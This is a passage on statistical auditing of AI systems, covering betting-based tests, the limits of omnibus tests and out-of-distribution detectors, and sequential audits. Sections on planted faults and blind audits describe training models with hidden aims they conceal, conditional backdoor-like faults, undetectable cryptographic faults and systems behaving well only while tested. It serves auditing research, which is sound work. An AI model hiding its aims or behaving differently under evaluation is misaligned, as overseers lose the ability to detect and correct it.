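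The mathematician Per Martin-Löf found a version of this idea in the 1960s while looking for a definition of a random sequence. He used rejection regions in place of bets. Each of his tests is a series of regions that a program can generate, each inside the one before, with levels of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. All such tests can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The combined region at level 2⁻ⁿ joins test 1's region at level 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, test 2's region at level 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾, and so on. These levels add up to 2⁻ⁿ. If test 10 rejects a sequence at level 2⁻³⁰, the combined test rejects it at level 2⁻²⁰.

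Martin-Löf's combined test is universal, because it eventually rejects every infinite sequence that any test on the list rejects at arbitrarily small levels. *A New Start* shows that a sequence passes the combined test exactly when no bet can win an unlimited amount on it, counting only bets whose winnings a program can approximate from below.

### Codes as bets

Data compression gives a more practical view of the same idea. The null has its own ideal code, which spends −log₂ P(x) bits on result x, so that probable results get short descriptions. Suppose the auditor fixes another code in advance, which spends L(x) bits. If a reader can always tell where one description ends and the next begins, the quantities 2⁻ᴸ⁽ˣ⁾ add up to at most 1. The ratio

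2⁻ᴸ⁽ˣ⁾ / P(x)

is therefore an e-value. It is at least 2ᵏ exactly when the auditor's code is at least k bits shorter than the null's. By Markov's inequality, if the null is true, the auditor's code beats the null's own code by k bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. A saving of 5 bits is enough to reject at level 0.05.

Suppose the agent fails on every tenth run in a log of 100. If the claim is that runs fail independently at a rate of 1%, the code based on that claim needs about 68 bits to record the log. The bet on a 5% failure rate uses only the number of failures and multiplies the stake by about 240,000, which is equivalent to saving 18 bits. A code that can express "every tenth run fails" in 20 bits saves about 48. The extra 30 bits come from the regular spacing, which might point to a counter or a scheduled job that interferes with the agent. An auditor could get some of this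 benefit from ordinary compression software, as long as they choose the software before seeing the log.

Martin-Löf's test includes every test a computer could carry out, but the auditor still needs judgement to choose a reference machine, which is the computer or programming language for which the auditor writes the programs. Program length depends on this choice. One language might express a pattern in 20 bits and another in 70. The pattern would then save 48 bits on this log in the first language and nothing in the second.

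The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines, meaning machines that can each imitate any other, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same data differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data. That number becomes negligible as the log grows, but with only 100 runs it can easily determine whether the claim is rejected.

The universal test also cannot be computed. If it could, an auditor would have a computable bet that did at least as well as every other computable bet, up to a constant factor. In a fair bet on the next run, at least one possible outcome leaves the stake no larger. A second program could calculate that outcome each time and produce it, so the auditor's stake would never grow. But another computable bet could predict the resulting sequence and win without limit, so the auditor's bet would not be universal.

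A computer can approximate the universal stake by running more and more betting programs for longer and longer. The estimate never falls, so once it passes $20 the auditor can safely reject the claim. Until then, the auditor can't tell whether the next program would push the estimate past $20.

*A New Start* concludes that Martin-Löf's definition does not provide a canonical choice of tests. Its objections go beyond the reference machine. Mathematicians can define wider classes of tests, some of which have no universal member, and the thesis chapter gives reasons to doubt that the theory of computation justifies stopping at any particular class. For an auditor, the universal test is mainly useful as a limit. It shows that a test can cover a very wide range of faults at once if it requires stronger evidence for faults that are harder to describe.

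### Why the bet must come before the result

Bets also make sense of Cournot's principle, an old rule that an event with a very small probability will not, for practical purposes, happen. Taken literally, the rule is false, because every detailed log records a very improbable outcome that did happen. Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, add that the event must be specified before the trial and that there must be only one trial. If people could name enough improbable events, or repeat the trial often enough, one of the events would probably happen.

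An imaginary lottery in the state of Georgia illustrates the difficulty. John runs it, about 4 million people buy over 10 million tickets, and his wife Donna wins with one of her three tickets. Journalists allege that the lottery was rigged. John replies that somebody had to win, and that any stranger with three tickets would have had the same tiny chance of winning, but nobody would have been suspicious if the stranger had won.

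John is right that Donna's small chance of winning isn't enough to convict him. Nobody had named her before the draw, and whoever won, a critic could have pointed to their small chance afterwards. But a critic could easily have named the event "the winner is a close relative or friend of the organiser" beforehand. If those people held 100 tickets between them, the event had a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and a $1 bet on it would have paid about $100,000.

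Gurevich and Passmore therefore relax the rule. An event can count if someone specifies it independently of the result, even afterwards. A very short description suggests independence, because people could naturally have written it in advance. They compare two sequences of 41 coin tosses. One is a jumble, and the other is all heads except for the last toss. Both have probability 2⁻⁴¹ if the coin is fair, but only the second makes people suspect cheating.

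One of their real cases is that of Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who ran the draws for the top line of the ballot. Democrats won 40 out of 41. If each draw had given them an even chance, the probability of at least 40 wins would have been about 1 in 52 billion. Any opponent could have written down "the clerk's own party nearly always wins" before the first draw. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure, and Caputo went unpunished.

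A universal machine is little help in the lottery case because it has no information about who is married to whom, so Donna's name may take as many bits as any stranger's. Gurevich and Passmore instead choose a small vocabulary that suits the case, with terms such as "close relative of John", and measure the length of a description in that vocabulary. The vocabulary has to stay small because if it can describe every ticket holder briefly, every possible winner looks suspicious.

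Auditors reading logs may also be tempted to choose a group because of the failures they see in it. Suppose an auditor notices that the agent failed on 4 of 20 contracts in Portuguese. A bet on a failure rate of 10% for these contracts would have turned $1 into about $2,200 against the claim that the rate is at most 1%. That overstates the evidence, because the auditor picked the group after seeing the failures. If 1,000 groups had seemed equally worth betting on beforehand, splitting the $1 equally would have put a tenth of a cent on Portuguese contracts, which would have grown to only about $2.20. With 50 groups, the share on Portuguese contracts would have grown to about $44, enough to reject the claim.

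Treating 1/p as the factor by which a bet multiplied its stake is a similar mistake. Five failures in 100 runs have a p-value of 0.0034, but to multiply the stake by 1/0.0034, or about 290, an auditor would have needed to make an all-or-nothing bet at a level of exactly 0.0034, which they could have chosen only by knowing the result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that 1/p generally isn't an e-value, and that its expected value is infinite when the p-value is exact. Shafer suggests converting a p-value to 1/√p − 1, though he admits that the formula is one arbitrary choice among infinitely many. It gives about 16 here, compared with 62 for the auditor who had committed to the bet on 5%.

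Auditors must still choose the vocabulary, the event and how short a description has to be, among other things. Gurevich and Passmore call this an "annoying freedom". They think theorists cannot remove it, but that experience, historical records and standardisation can gradually reduce it. Auditors can start reducing it by publishing their list of groups and the stake on each before anyone reads a log. A developer may still object that Portuguese contracts got too large a share of the stake, but can no longer suspect that the auditor chose that share because of failures in the logs.

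## Finding out what a broad test can detect

Auditors who have no particular fault in mind often use a broad (or omnibus) test, which is meant to detect any departure from the claim. But a broad test has implied alternatives like any other, and it can have little chance of detecting faults that don't resemble them. Before relying on a clean result, an auditor needs to know which faults the test would probably have caught.

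### Why a useful test favours some faults

Suppose a claim makes 100 outcomes equally probable, and a tester rejects it on 5 of them. The test's level is 0.05. Suppose also that a fault makes the system produce one particular outcome every time. The test has power 1 if that outcome is among the 5 and power 0 otherwise. A tester with no idea which outcome the fault produces has to average over all 100, and the average power is 0.05 whichever 5 outcomes the tester chose to reject on.

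The same is true of less extreme faults. If we take any alternative over N outcomes and average over every way of reassigning its probabilities to the outcomes, each outcome has probability 1/N. A rejection region of αN outcomes therefore has average power α, the same as a lottery that rejects the claim with probability α regardless of the data. A region can beat the lottery on some reassignments only by doing worse on others.

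This argument requires a uniform null distribution, which is a weak restriction because the first of Le Lan and Dinh's transformations makes almost any continuous distribution uniform. The office agent's four outcomes aren't equally probable under the developer's claim, but we can split them into 200 equally probable parts: 196 for outcome 1, one each for outcomes 2 and 3, and two for outcome 4. The regions {2, 3} and {4} each contain two parts, so both have an average power of 0.01 against a fault that is equally likely to concentrate the agent's runs on any of the 200 parts.

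However, in 196 of those 200 cases, the "fault" would make the agent finish every task without breaking a rule, so no auditor needs to guard against it. The argument shows that a tester who refuses to favour any alternative gains nothing by testing, but safety auditors have good reasons to favour some.

The argument also covers only a single observation. With several, the tester can look for repeats, because relabelling changes which outcome occurs but not whether it occurs twice. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the null and the alternative give to any set of outcomes. Two observations match with probability 1/N under a uniform null, and with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/N under the alternative. Among n observations, the null predicts about n²/(2N) matching pairs, with random variation of about n/√(2N). The alternative adds at least 2ε²n²/N pairs on average.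 This excess stands out from the random variation once n is of the order of

√N / ε².

Theorists have proved that any test that has to work against every alternative at distance ε needs at least roughly √N/ε² observations, where N is the number of possible outcomes. With a million outcomes and an ε of 0.1, that is 100,000 observations, whereas estimating all the probabilities separately would take about 100 million. Even the smaller requirement can be impossible to meet. If a reply consists of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10⁶⁰ possible replies, and √N is 10³⁰. Auditors therefore have to group replies into a few categories, and a test that uses only the categories can't detect a fault that changes the replies within one of them.

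### What breadth costs

Suppose an auditor sorts the agent's tasks into 100 kinds and measures how many standard errors each kind's failure rate lies above the claimed rate. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in such a measurement. If the claim is true, the auditor gets 100 independent numbers, each with a bell-shaped distribution around 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose a fault raises the average of one of these numbers by 3.

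An auditor who suspected that kind of task in advance would look only at its number and reject the claim if it exceeded 1.645. This test has a power of about 0.91. An auditor with no suspicion could use a chi-square test, which adds up the squares of all 100 numbers and rejects the claim if the sum exceeds 124.3. If the claim is true, the sum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14. The fault raises the mean by only 9, less than one standard deviation, so the power is about 0.16.

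The table adds two other tests. One rejects if the largest of the 100 numbers exceeds 3.29. The other uses their plain sum. All four tests have a level of about 0.05.

| Test | Shift of 3 in kind 1 | Shift of 3 in another kind | Shift of 0.3 in every kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 only | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Chi-square over all 100 kinds | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Largest of the 100 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
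| Sum of the 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The chi-square test has the same power in every column because its power depends only on the overall size of the shift, which is 3 in each case. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Equal power may appeal to an auditor who can't decide what to look for, but an auditor who expects a fault to affect just one kind of task does much better with a test based on the largest number, without guessing which kind.

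To match the aimed test's power of 0.91, the chi-square test needs a shift of about 7.1 standard errors instead of 3. The shift produced by a fault of fixed size grows with the square root of the amount of data, so the auditor would need nearly six times as much data. The gap between the two tests widens as the number of kinds of task grows. *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003) considers tests that maximise worst-case power over d directions, where a direction is a pattern of shifts. It shows that the shift these tests need to reach a given power grows in proportion to d to the power ¼. Going from 100 kinds of task to 10,000 should therefore roughly triple the required shift, and for the chi-square test it rises from about 7 standard errors to about 21.

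### A limit on how many faults one test can find

Someone might hope for a cleverer broad test that does well in every direction. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that there isn't one. He assumes bell-shaped noise and faults that shift the averages without changing the noise. Take any test of level α and any set of perpendicular directions, such as a shift in one kind of task, a shift in another, and so on. For each direction, find the largest difference between the test's power and α at shifts of up to K standard errors. The squares of these differences add up to at most

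α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

The proof treats the test's verdict as a random quantity between 0 and 1. Its average under the null is α, so its variance is at most α(1 − α). The test's power against a fault, minus α, equals the covariance between the verdict and that fault's likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratios for perpendicular directions are independent, and a quantity with limited variance can't covary strongly with many independent quantities.

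For example, the bound is about 2.55 when the level is 0.05 and K is 2. A test aimed at one direction has a power of 0.64 against a shift of 2 standard errors. By Janssen's bound, no test can have a power of 0.35 or more in more than 28 perpendicular directions, even if the auditor has sorted the tasks into thousands of kinds. The bound is much less informative for larger shifts. At 3 standard errors, it allows a power of 0.55 in more than 1,500 directions, but the chi-square test reaches that power in far fewer.

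Janssen proves that this limit holds at every sample size for a specially constructed family of continuous distributions, if we measure faults in units inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. More data makes smaller faults detectable, but for faults of any given size in standard errors, the test is still sensitive in only a limited number of directions. He advises statisticians to study the tests in their software packages to find out which alternatives each one is best at detecting.

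Defenders of broad tests can reply that many of them are consistent, meaning that they will eventually detect any fixed fault if the auditor keeps collecting data. Inglot and Ledwina (1996) prove a stronger result in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*. They study a test that looks for departures in an ordered list of patterns and uses the data to choose how far down the list to go. For a large set of alternatives that gradually approach the null, they show that in the limit this test is as efficient as the best test for each alternative. They conclude that these tests, unlike the classical ones, really are omnibus tests.

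Janssen's 2003 paper describes intermediate efficiency as only "some sort of consistency" and adds that no adaptive test is superior overall. Janssen and those who rely on intermediate efficiency can both be right, because intermediate efficiency describes what happens in the limit, while Janssen's point is about what a test can do against barely detectable faults. An auditor with 299 runs should pay more attention to Janssen's point, since an audit of that size will miss the faults that take the most data to detect.

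### When a test cannot check its own assumptions

Most of the tests so far assume that runs are independent and share one failure rate. *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (Freedman, 2009) argues that the log can't confirm these assumptions unless we narrow down the ways they might fail. Without additional structure, no test can determine whether a distribution is continuous or has a density. Even if we assume smooth distributions, no test of independence works against general forms of dependence. If we also assume independence, tests still generally lack power to tell whether all the observations come from the same distribution.

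Suppose the claim is that each of 100 runs fails independently with a probability of 1%. The alternative is that the agent's failures follow a fixed schedule, perhaps because it always fails on certain documents and never on others, so each run has a failure probability of either 0 or 1. If someone creates the schedule by giving each run an independent 1% chance of being scheduled to fail, the resulting log has exactly the distribution that the claim implies. No test can therefore reject the claim more often, on average over these schedules, than it would if the claim were true. A test can be good at detecting a regular schedule, such as a failure on every tenth run, but only by having less power against other schedules.

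In *Limits of Econometrics*, Freedman says that researchers seldom report model checks in applied papers and should probably use them more often. He thinks the checks work when a model breaks down in some fairly local way, but doubts that they can lead to the right model without strong prior theory. In the 2009 paper, he says that it is hard to resolve uncertainty about a model's form without external calibration, which means comparing the model with something outside the data used to fit it.

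### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The same limits apply to anomaly detectors, which have to judge one input at a time. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) treats the detector as a test of the null hypothesis that an input comes from the ordinary distribution, and even allows the detector to know that distribution exactly. The detector flags an input if its test statistic falls in a rejection region. The paper proves that if several inputs share at least some values of the statistic, there are always unfamiliar distributions that the detector flags exactly as often as it flags ordinary inputs.

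The proof constructs alternatives that the test cannot detect by changing which inputs occur for each value of the test statistic while keeping the statistic's distribution the same. Any test based only on that statistic therefore rejects with the same probability as it did before the change.

For example, the developer's claim about the office agent gives outcomes 2 and 3 the same probability, 0.005. Suppose a fault turns every outcome 2 into an outcome 3, so that whenever the agent leaves a task unfinished, it also breaks a rule. Outcome 3 now has probability 0.01 and outcome 2 never happens. A test that uses only each outcome's probability under the claim can't detect this, because the claim makes the two outcomes equally probable. The rejection region {2, 3} has power 0.01 against this fault, the same as its level.

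Zhang and colleagues give an example with two independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. Changing the second number's sign to match the first's produces one unfamiliar distribution. Moving each point to the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, without changing its distance from the centre produces another. Both changes leave the distribution of density values the same, so neither a low-density test nor a typicality test can detect them. But a tester who thought to check whether the two numbers were equal would catch the second fault every time and almost never raise a false alarm. These faults are therefore undetectable only by particular tests, and any other test will miss some faults too.

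Unlike Le Lan and Dinh, Zhang and colleagues blame inaccurate models for the failure of density-based detectors on real images. If ordinary inputs never include house numbers, the true density of a picture of a house number is zero, and no change of scale can raise it. Le Lan and Dinh's results assume that the density is positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues find it reasonable to assume that even an infinite sample of animal and vehicle photographs would contain no picture of a house number, but they concede that nobody can test this.

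They also show that a small modelling error is enough to cause the failure. Suppose there are 1,000,000 ordinary images, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that never occur. A model moves 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar images. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of 0.000001, while each ordinary image has 0.00000099, so the detector ranks every unfamiliar image as more ordinary than every ordinary one. Yet the average log probability of ordinary images, a common measure of how well a model fits, falls only from −13.82 to −13.83, so a developer who reported this measure would seem to have an excellent model.

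A wrong model can also detect unfamiliar inputs better than the right one. Zhang and colleagues used images generated by Glow, a model trained on CIFAR-10, as the ordinary images and celebrity faces as the unfamiliar ones. A detector that used Glow's own densities, which are exactly right for the images it generates, had a 96% chance of ranking a random face as stranger than a random ordinary image. A second model, partially trained on 40,000 of the generated images, reached 98%. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector for faces uses the ratio between the density of ordinary images and the density of faces, and the second model's errors presumably brought its scores a little closer to that ratio.

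In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether an algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from ordinary training data. They call the task learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm approaches the best performance that its class of models allows, at a rate that holds for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. If every possible combination is under consideration, the task isn't learnable for any class of models that offers more than one way of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

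One reason is that the two groups overlap. Suppose a type of contract makes up 1% of ordinary inputs and half of unfamiliar ones. The detector should accept this type if unfamiliar inputs are rare, and flag it if they make up more than about 2% of all inputs. But the training data contain only ordinary inputs, so they give no estimate of how common unfamiliar ones will be.

Fang and colleagues then assume that the groups never overlap. The task is still not learnable if the models have limited flexibility, can flag any given input, and have no limit on how many inputs they can accept. Intuitively, a limited model has to generalise from the inputs it has seen to similar ones, and the unfamiliar inputs could be among them. Limited flexibility normally helps to guarantee success in supervised learning, where the training data include labelled examples of every category.

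They also prove positive results, under further conditions:

- **A finite number of possible inputs.** If the groups don't overlap and all ordinary inputs belong to one category, the task can be learnable, but only if the class of models includes nearly every way of dividing the inputs.
- **A finite number of ordinary distributions.** The task is learnable if and only if, for each of them, a single classifier can come close to the best possible performance on the ordinary inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them.

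Digital images technically meet the first condition. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images, so a guarantee about what happens as the training set grows may mean little in practice. The second condition is more useful because it requires the engineer to specify which unfamiliar distributions might occur. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers need different algorithms for different situations and shouldn't expect a universal one.

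*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case, instead of one amount having to be enough for all. This relaxation is reasonable, but an engineer who doesn't know which case applies may not know whether the training set is large enough.

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a learned system can contain deliberate faults that no efficient test can detect.

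### Measuring detection with planted faults

An auditor cannot learn from these theorems how well a particular test detects a particular fault, but can find out by putting a known fault into the system and running the test. This is a form of the external calibration that Freedman recommended.

Testing with a planted fault can reveal problems that a power calculation leaves out. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 5% of customers' tasks. A test that rejects the claim "the violation rate is at most 1%" after seven or more failures in 299 runs has a calculated power of 0.99 against this agent. But if the test tasks trigger the fault only half as often as real tasks do, and the reviewer misses 40% of violations, the reviewer records violations in only 1.5% of runs and the power falls to about 0.17. An auditor who planted the fault and ran the whole procedure several times would discover the low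 power without having to know which step had gone wrong.

The easiest way to plant a fault is to doctor the logs, for instance by inserting a leaked record, but this tests only the reviewer. A hidden instruction can make the agent misbehave during a run, which also tests whether the tasks give it an opportunity to misbehave. Developers can also train a copy of the system on examples of the fault, so that the fault becomes part of its learned behaviour. They can make such a fault appear only in certain situations, such as contracts in Portuguese, and vary how often it appears to see how this affects the detection rate.

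Whichever method they use, the developers should use their knowledge of when the fault appears to check that it is there. They should then mix the faulty copies with clean ones without telling the auditors which are which. Without clean copies, an auditor who called every system faulty would get a perfect score.

Here are invented results for 40 copies of the office agent.

| What the developers planted | Copies | Copies the auditors called faulty |
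|---|---|---|
| Sends records to anyone who claims to be a manager | 5 | 5 |
| Deletes files to finish faster | 5 | 5 |
| Reports unfinished work as finished | 5 | 5 |
| Breaks rules only on contracts in Portuguese | 5 | 1 |
| Nothing | 20 | 1 |

The auditors found 16 of the 20 faulty copies, a detection rate of 80%, with an exact 95% interval from 56% to 94%. The lower end is the detection rate at which 16 or more detections would have a probability of 0.025, and the upper end is the rate at which 16 or fewer would have that probability. The auditors also wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean copies, which gives an estimated false alarm rate of 5% and an interval from 0.1% to 25%.

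The interval for the detection rate treats the 20 copies as independent, but they clearly aren't, because the auditors nearly always found three of the faults and nearly always missed the fourth. If we want to know how well they would do on a new kind of fault, we have four observations, not 20. If we count a kind as found when the auditors catch most of its copies, they found three of the four, and the interval for the share of kinds they would find runs from 19% to 99%. Making more copies of the same four faults wouldn't narrow it. To show with 95% confidence that the auditors find more than 90% of kinds, the developers would need to test 29 different kinds with no misses, and that assumes those kinds are a random sample of the ones that matter.

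### Blind audits for hidden aims

Planted faults are particularly useful when the worry is about a system's aims, because a system with bad aims might behave well throughout a test. Developers can train a model to pursue some aim and not to reveal it when asked, then see whether auditors who haven't been told the aim can work it out. Unlike in an ordinary audit, the developers know the correct answer and can compare the auditors' report with it.

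An auditor who reports that the model "may be seeking approval" could claim to have found any of many different aims. The developers should therefore write down in advance what a correct report has to contain, and judges who don't know which auditor wrote which report should apply that standard. Some auditors should also receive a model with no planted aim, to show how often auditors report one that isn't there.

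Developers can also vary what the auditors are allowed to use. Some might only talk to the model, while others might examine its internal workings or search its training data. This matters because Santos-Grueiro's theorem rules out only tests that rely on behaviour in the evaluated situations. If auditors succeed only when they can search the training data, a customer who can only talk to the model has little reason to be reassured by their success.

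Such audits take a lot of skilled work, so there will probably be few of them. If four teams examine one model and three identify its aim, the interval for the success rate is again 19% to 99%, and it applies only to teams like these working on that aim. Comparisons need even more audits. Suppose nine out of ten teams succeed with access to the model's internals, and four out of another ten succeed without it. If access made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large in favour of access would be 0.029. That is fairly good evidence that access helps with this model, but the 20 audits provide little evidence about whether it would help with a different aim.

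### From planted faults to natural ones

The weakest step in the method is inferring that an audit that finds 80% of planted faults also finds 80% of natural ones. The detection rate estimates the audit's severity against the planted faults, meaning the probability that the audit would expose them. But developers can plant only faults they have thought of, and the auditors' methods may well come from the same people and ideas.

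Suppose the planted faults represent 60% of the natural faults that might occur, and the audit finds 80% of that group. It then finds at least 48% of all natural faults, which is 80% of 60%. If it also finds every fault of the remaining kinds, the total is 88%. Planting more faults of the same kinds can make the 80% estimate more precise, but it doesn't narrow the range between 48% and 88%. The 60% is also an assumption, and if nobody knows the real share, the range is 0% to 100%.

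Research on anomaly detectors suggests this worry is justified. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Glow's densities separated celebrity faces from ordinary images very well. An engineer who had used the faces as planted anomalies would have expected the method to work well. But Zhang and colleagues also report that density-based detection does worse than chance at detecting house numbers when the generative models were trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary images in the face experiment came from Glow itself rather than from CIFAR-10, but it shows that detection rates for two sets of unfamiliar images can differ widely. Density scoring also gave uneven results in the experiments by Järve and colleagues.

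The way a fault is planted can also make it unusually easy to find. Training a copy on a few hundred examples of leaking may change its internal workings in ways that a natural fault wouldn't, so auditors could be detecting the extra training and not the leak. Developers can check this by training other copies in the same way to have a harmless trait, such as a preference for a certain font. If the auditors call 16 of 20 leaking copies faulty but also flag 14 of 20 harmless ones, most of their apparent success does not come from detecting leaks. Conversely, a planted fault that the developers have carefully concealed could be harder to find than a natural one.

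To estimate how well an audit detects unanticipated faults, one group of auditors can develop it using certain kinds of fault while another group, without consulting the first, plants different kinds. If the detection rate falls from 80% on the first group's faults to 50% on the second's, the audit depends heavily on knowing what to look for, and 50% is the better forecast for a fault that nobody has anticipated. Even 50% may be too high, because both groups can plant only faults that people have imagined.

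Natural faults that came to light later are better evidence than planted ones. If a company learns that an old version of its agent leaked records, it can keep that version and give it to auditors who haven't heard about the leak. METR's review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 noted minor misaligned behaviour, a natural fault that had escaped an audit. With a collection of such cases, auditors could directly compare detection rates for natural and planted faults. The collection would still lean towards faults that are easy to find, because somebody eventually noticed each of them.

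## Running an audit that chooses its next case as it goes

Checking a single case can take a long time. A doctor may have to reread a patient's notes to decide whether a system summarised them correctly, and a reviewer may need an hour to follow an agent through a long log. Auditors who can check only a few cases therefore use early results to choose later ones. If the first failures seem to involve contracts in Portuguese, for example, they try more of those. Zhou and colleagues observe that developers often work with only 10 to 50 test cases, and decide what to try next and when to stop while they are still collecting data.

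### Why the ordinary p-value fails

An ordinary p-value assumes that the auditor decided in advance how many cases to check and where to draw them from. Stopping as soon as the p-value is low breaks that assumption and raises the rate of false rejections. Choosing each case based on earlier results also means the cases are no longer a random sample. If the auditor keeps returning to the weakest kind of task, the failure rate in the log will be far above the system's average, so the log can't be used to test a claim about that average.

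Choosing a group because of its results also overstates the evidence, as it did with the Portuguese contracts. Suppose a system's true success rate is exactly the required 83% in each of 28 task categories, and an auditor tries 10 cases in each. Five failures in 10 have a p-value of 0.017, but the auditor has a 38% chance of finding at least one category with five or more failures. Bonferroni's correction doesn't help an auditor who invents new groups along the way.

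Zhou and colleagues use bets instead, because a bet only has to be fair given everything the auditor has already seen. They first had to work out which claims such an audit could test.

### Two nulls that are not opposites

Here ε is the minimum share of use in the definition of a failure mode, and q is the required average score. The null hypothesis for the model is, as before, that no failure mode exists. An auditor can reject it without knowing the failure mode's exact boundaries.

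The auditor's null hypothesis is that its search strategy settles on failure modes within the first m cases, so that every group it picks from then on scores below q. Rejecting this null means the system has passed this particular audit.

| Situation | Model's null | Auditor's null |
|---|---|---|
| No failure mode exists | True | False |
| One exists, and the auditor settles on it in time | False | True |
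| One exists, and the auditor does not settle on it in time | False | False |

The two nulls can't both be true, because nobody can settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist. The auditor can therefore test each at the 0.05 level and still have at most a 5% chance of any false rejection. But in the bottom row both nulls are false, so either rejection would be correct. The audit ends with whichever rejection comes first, so a faulty system can pass without any statistical error.

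The nulls become opposites in the limit if the auditor's strategy is consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, every group the strategy picks from some point on scores below q. If the auditor settles on a failure mode, one exists, so the model's null is false. If a failure mode exists, a consistent strategy settles on one after some number of cases, and a large enough m allows for that number. Passing the audit would then mean that the system has no failure mode.

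The theorem relies almost entirely on the strategy being consistent. Some strategies are, such as sampling at random while fitting a statistical model to predict which inputs score badly. But the theorem gives no figure for how large m has to be, and a strategy that finds the fault after 10,000 cases is of little use to an auditor who can run only 100.

### Betting against the model

In each round, the auditor uses the results so far to pick a group, draws a case from it at random, scores the system's answer as right or wrong, and updates the stake. Suppose the standard q is 0.83 and the auditor bets that the chosen group scores only 0.63. The stake is then multiplied by

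(1 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.83) ≈ 2.18 after a failure, and 0.63 / 0.83 ≈ 0.76 after a success.

As with the earlier bets, the expected multiplier is at most 1 if the group meets the standard. This holds whichever group the auditor picks and for whatever reason, so the choice of group can't make the bet favourable when the model's null is true. The guarantee depends on the random draw, because an auditor who picks the contract that looks hardest is betting on a smaller group, whose share may be below ε.

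A stake that starts at $1 grows to about $35 after six failures in 10 cases, which is enough to reject at level 0.05. Five failures bring it to only about $12. The order can matter, because five failures within the first eight cases would have brought the stake to $21, and the auditor could have stopped there. If the auditor had committed in advance to exactly 10 cases from one group, five failures would have been enough to reject with an ordinary test. The threshold here is stricter because the auditor is free to change groups and stop at any time.

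If the audit budget runs out when the stake is about $12, the auditor can still draw a random number between 0 and 1 and reject the claim if the stake is at least 20 times that number (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023, *Auditing Fairness by Betting*). The auditor would then reject with probability 0.62, and the overall chance of a false rejection would still be at most 5%. The auditor can do this only once and can't collect more data afterwards. A developer might reasonably object to failing an audit on a random draw, even if the draw is fair.

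A poorly chosen bet reduces power here too. The table shows roughly how many cases it takes for the stake to reach $20 at its average growth rate, assuming the auditor has already found the weak group.

| True score of the group | Bet on 0.63 | Bet on 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 18 cases | 41 cases |
| 68% | 49 cases | 74 cases |
| 77% | The stake tends to shrink | 261 cases |

Any group that scores between about 74% and 83%, such as one at 77%, is below the standard, yet the bet on 0.63 tends to lose money on it.

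Zhou and colleagues therefore also let the auditor set the bet by estimating from earlier results how badly the next group will do. Another refinement reduces the effect of a slow start by dividing the initial dollar in advance among bets that start at different times. Suppose an auditor spends 40 cases on sound groups while learning where to look, and sees four failures. The bet on 0.63 has then shrunk to about a tenth of a cent and must grow 18,000-fold to reach $20. One cent set aside at the outset for a bet starting at case 41 would need to grow only 2,000-fold.

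### Why a system cannot pass early

Testing the auditor's null before case m is pointless. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before then, no test that is valid at every stopping time has more power than its level. Suppose m is 40 and every group in the first 39 cases met the standard. The auditor may find a failure mode at case 40 and keep choosing cases from it, which would make the auditor's null true, or may never find one, which would make it false. The first 39 results have the same probabilities either way, so a test that rarely rejects the null when it is true must reject it just as rarely when it is false.

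From case m onwards, the auditor makes the opposite bet, that the chosen groups score above the standard. With a bet on 0.93, each success multiplies the stake by 1.12 and each failure by 0.41. It takes 27 successes in a row to reach $20, so if m is 40, the system can pass at case 66 at the earliest. Each failure raises the number of successes needed by about eight.

Passing the audit supports only the conclusion that at least one of the groups picked from case m onwards met the standard. Suppose a system scores 99% on most tasks but 50% on contracts in Portuguese, which make up 5% of use. An auditor who samples from all tasks is in effect picking the group "everything", on which the system scores about 97%. The system will typically pass after about 78 cases, only about four of which involve Portuguese contracts. The auditor's null has been correctly rejected, but customers with Portuguese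 contracts still get a wrong answer half the time.

### What happened in the experiments

Zhou and colleagues first used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They simulated right and wrong answers instead of testing a real system, so that they would know where the fault was. The standard was 85%. In the faulty versions, chemistry scored 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%, while the other subjects met the standard. They repeated each simulation 100 times, with at most 250 cases per audit.

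An auditor who knew about the fault needed as few as 15 to 25 cases to reject the model's null. The best auditor who didn't know about it retrained a small neural network after every answer to predict where the system would fail. It also learned how to bet and allowed for a slow start. Auditors who sampled evenly across the known groups, or who learned where to look from 30 extra questions and then stopped learning, did much worse.

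These weaker auditors often passed the faulty systems. Dilution probably explains part of this. If a third of the cases come from a subject where the model scores 70% and the rest from subjects where it scores 90%, the average is about 83%, and a bet against the model gains little. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, so this fault was far larger than the 5% minimum for a failure mode. A fault near that minimum would presumably be harder to find.

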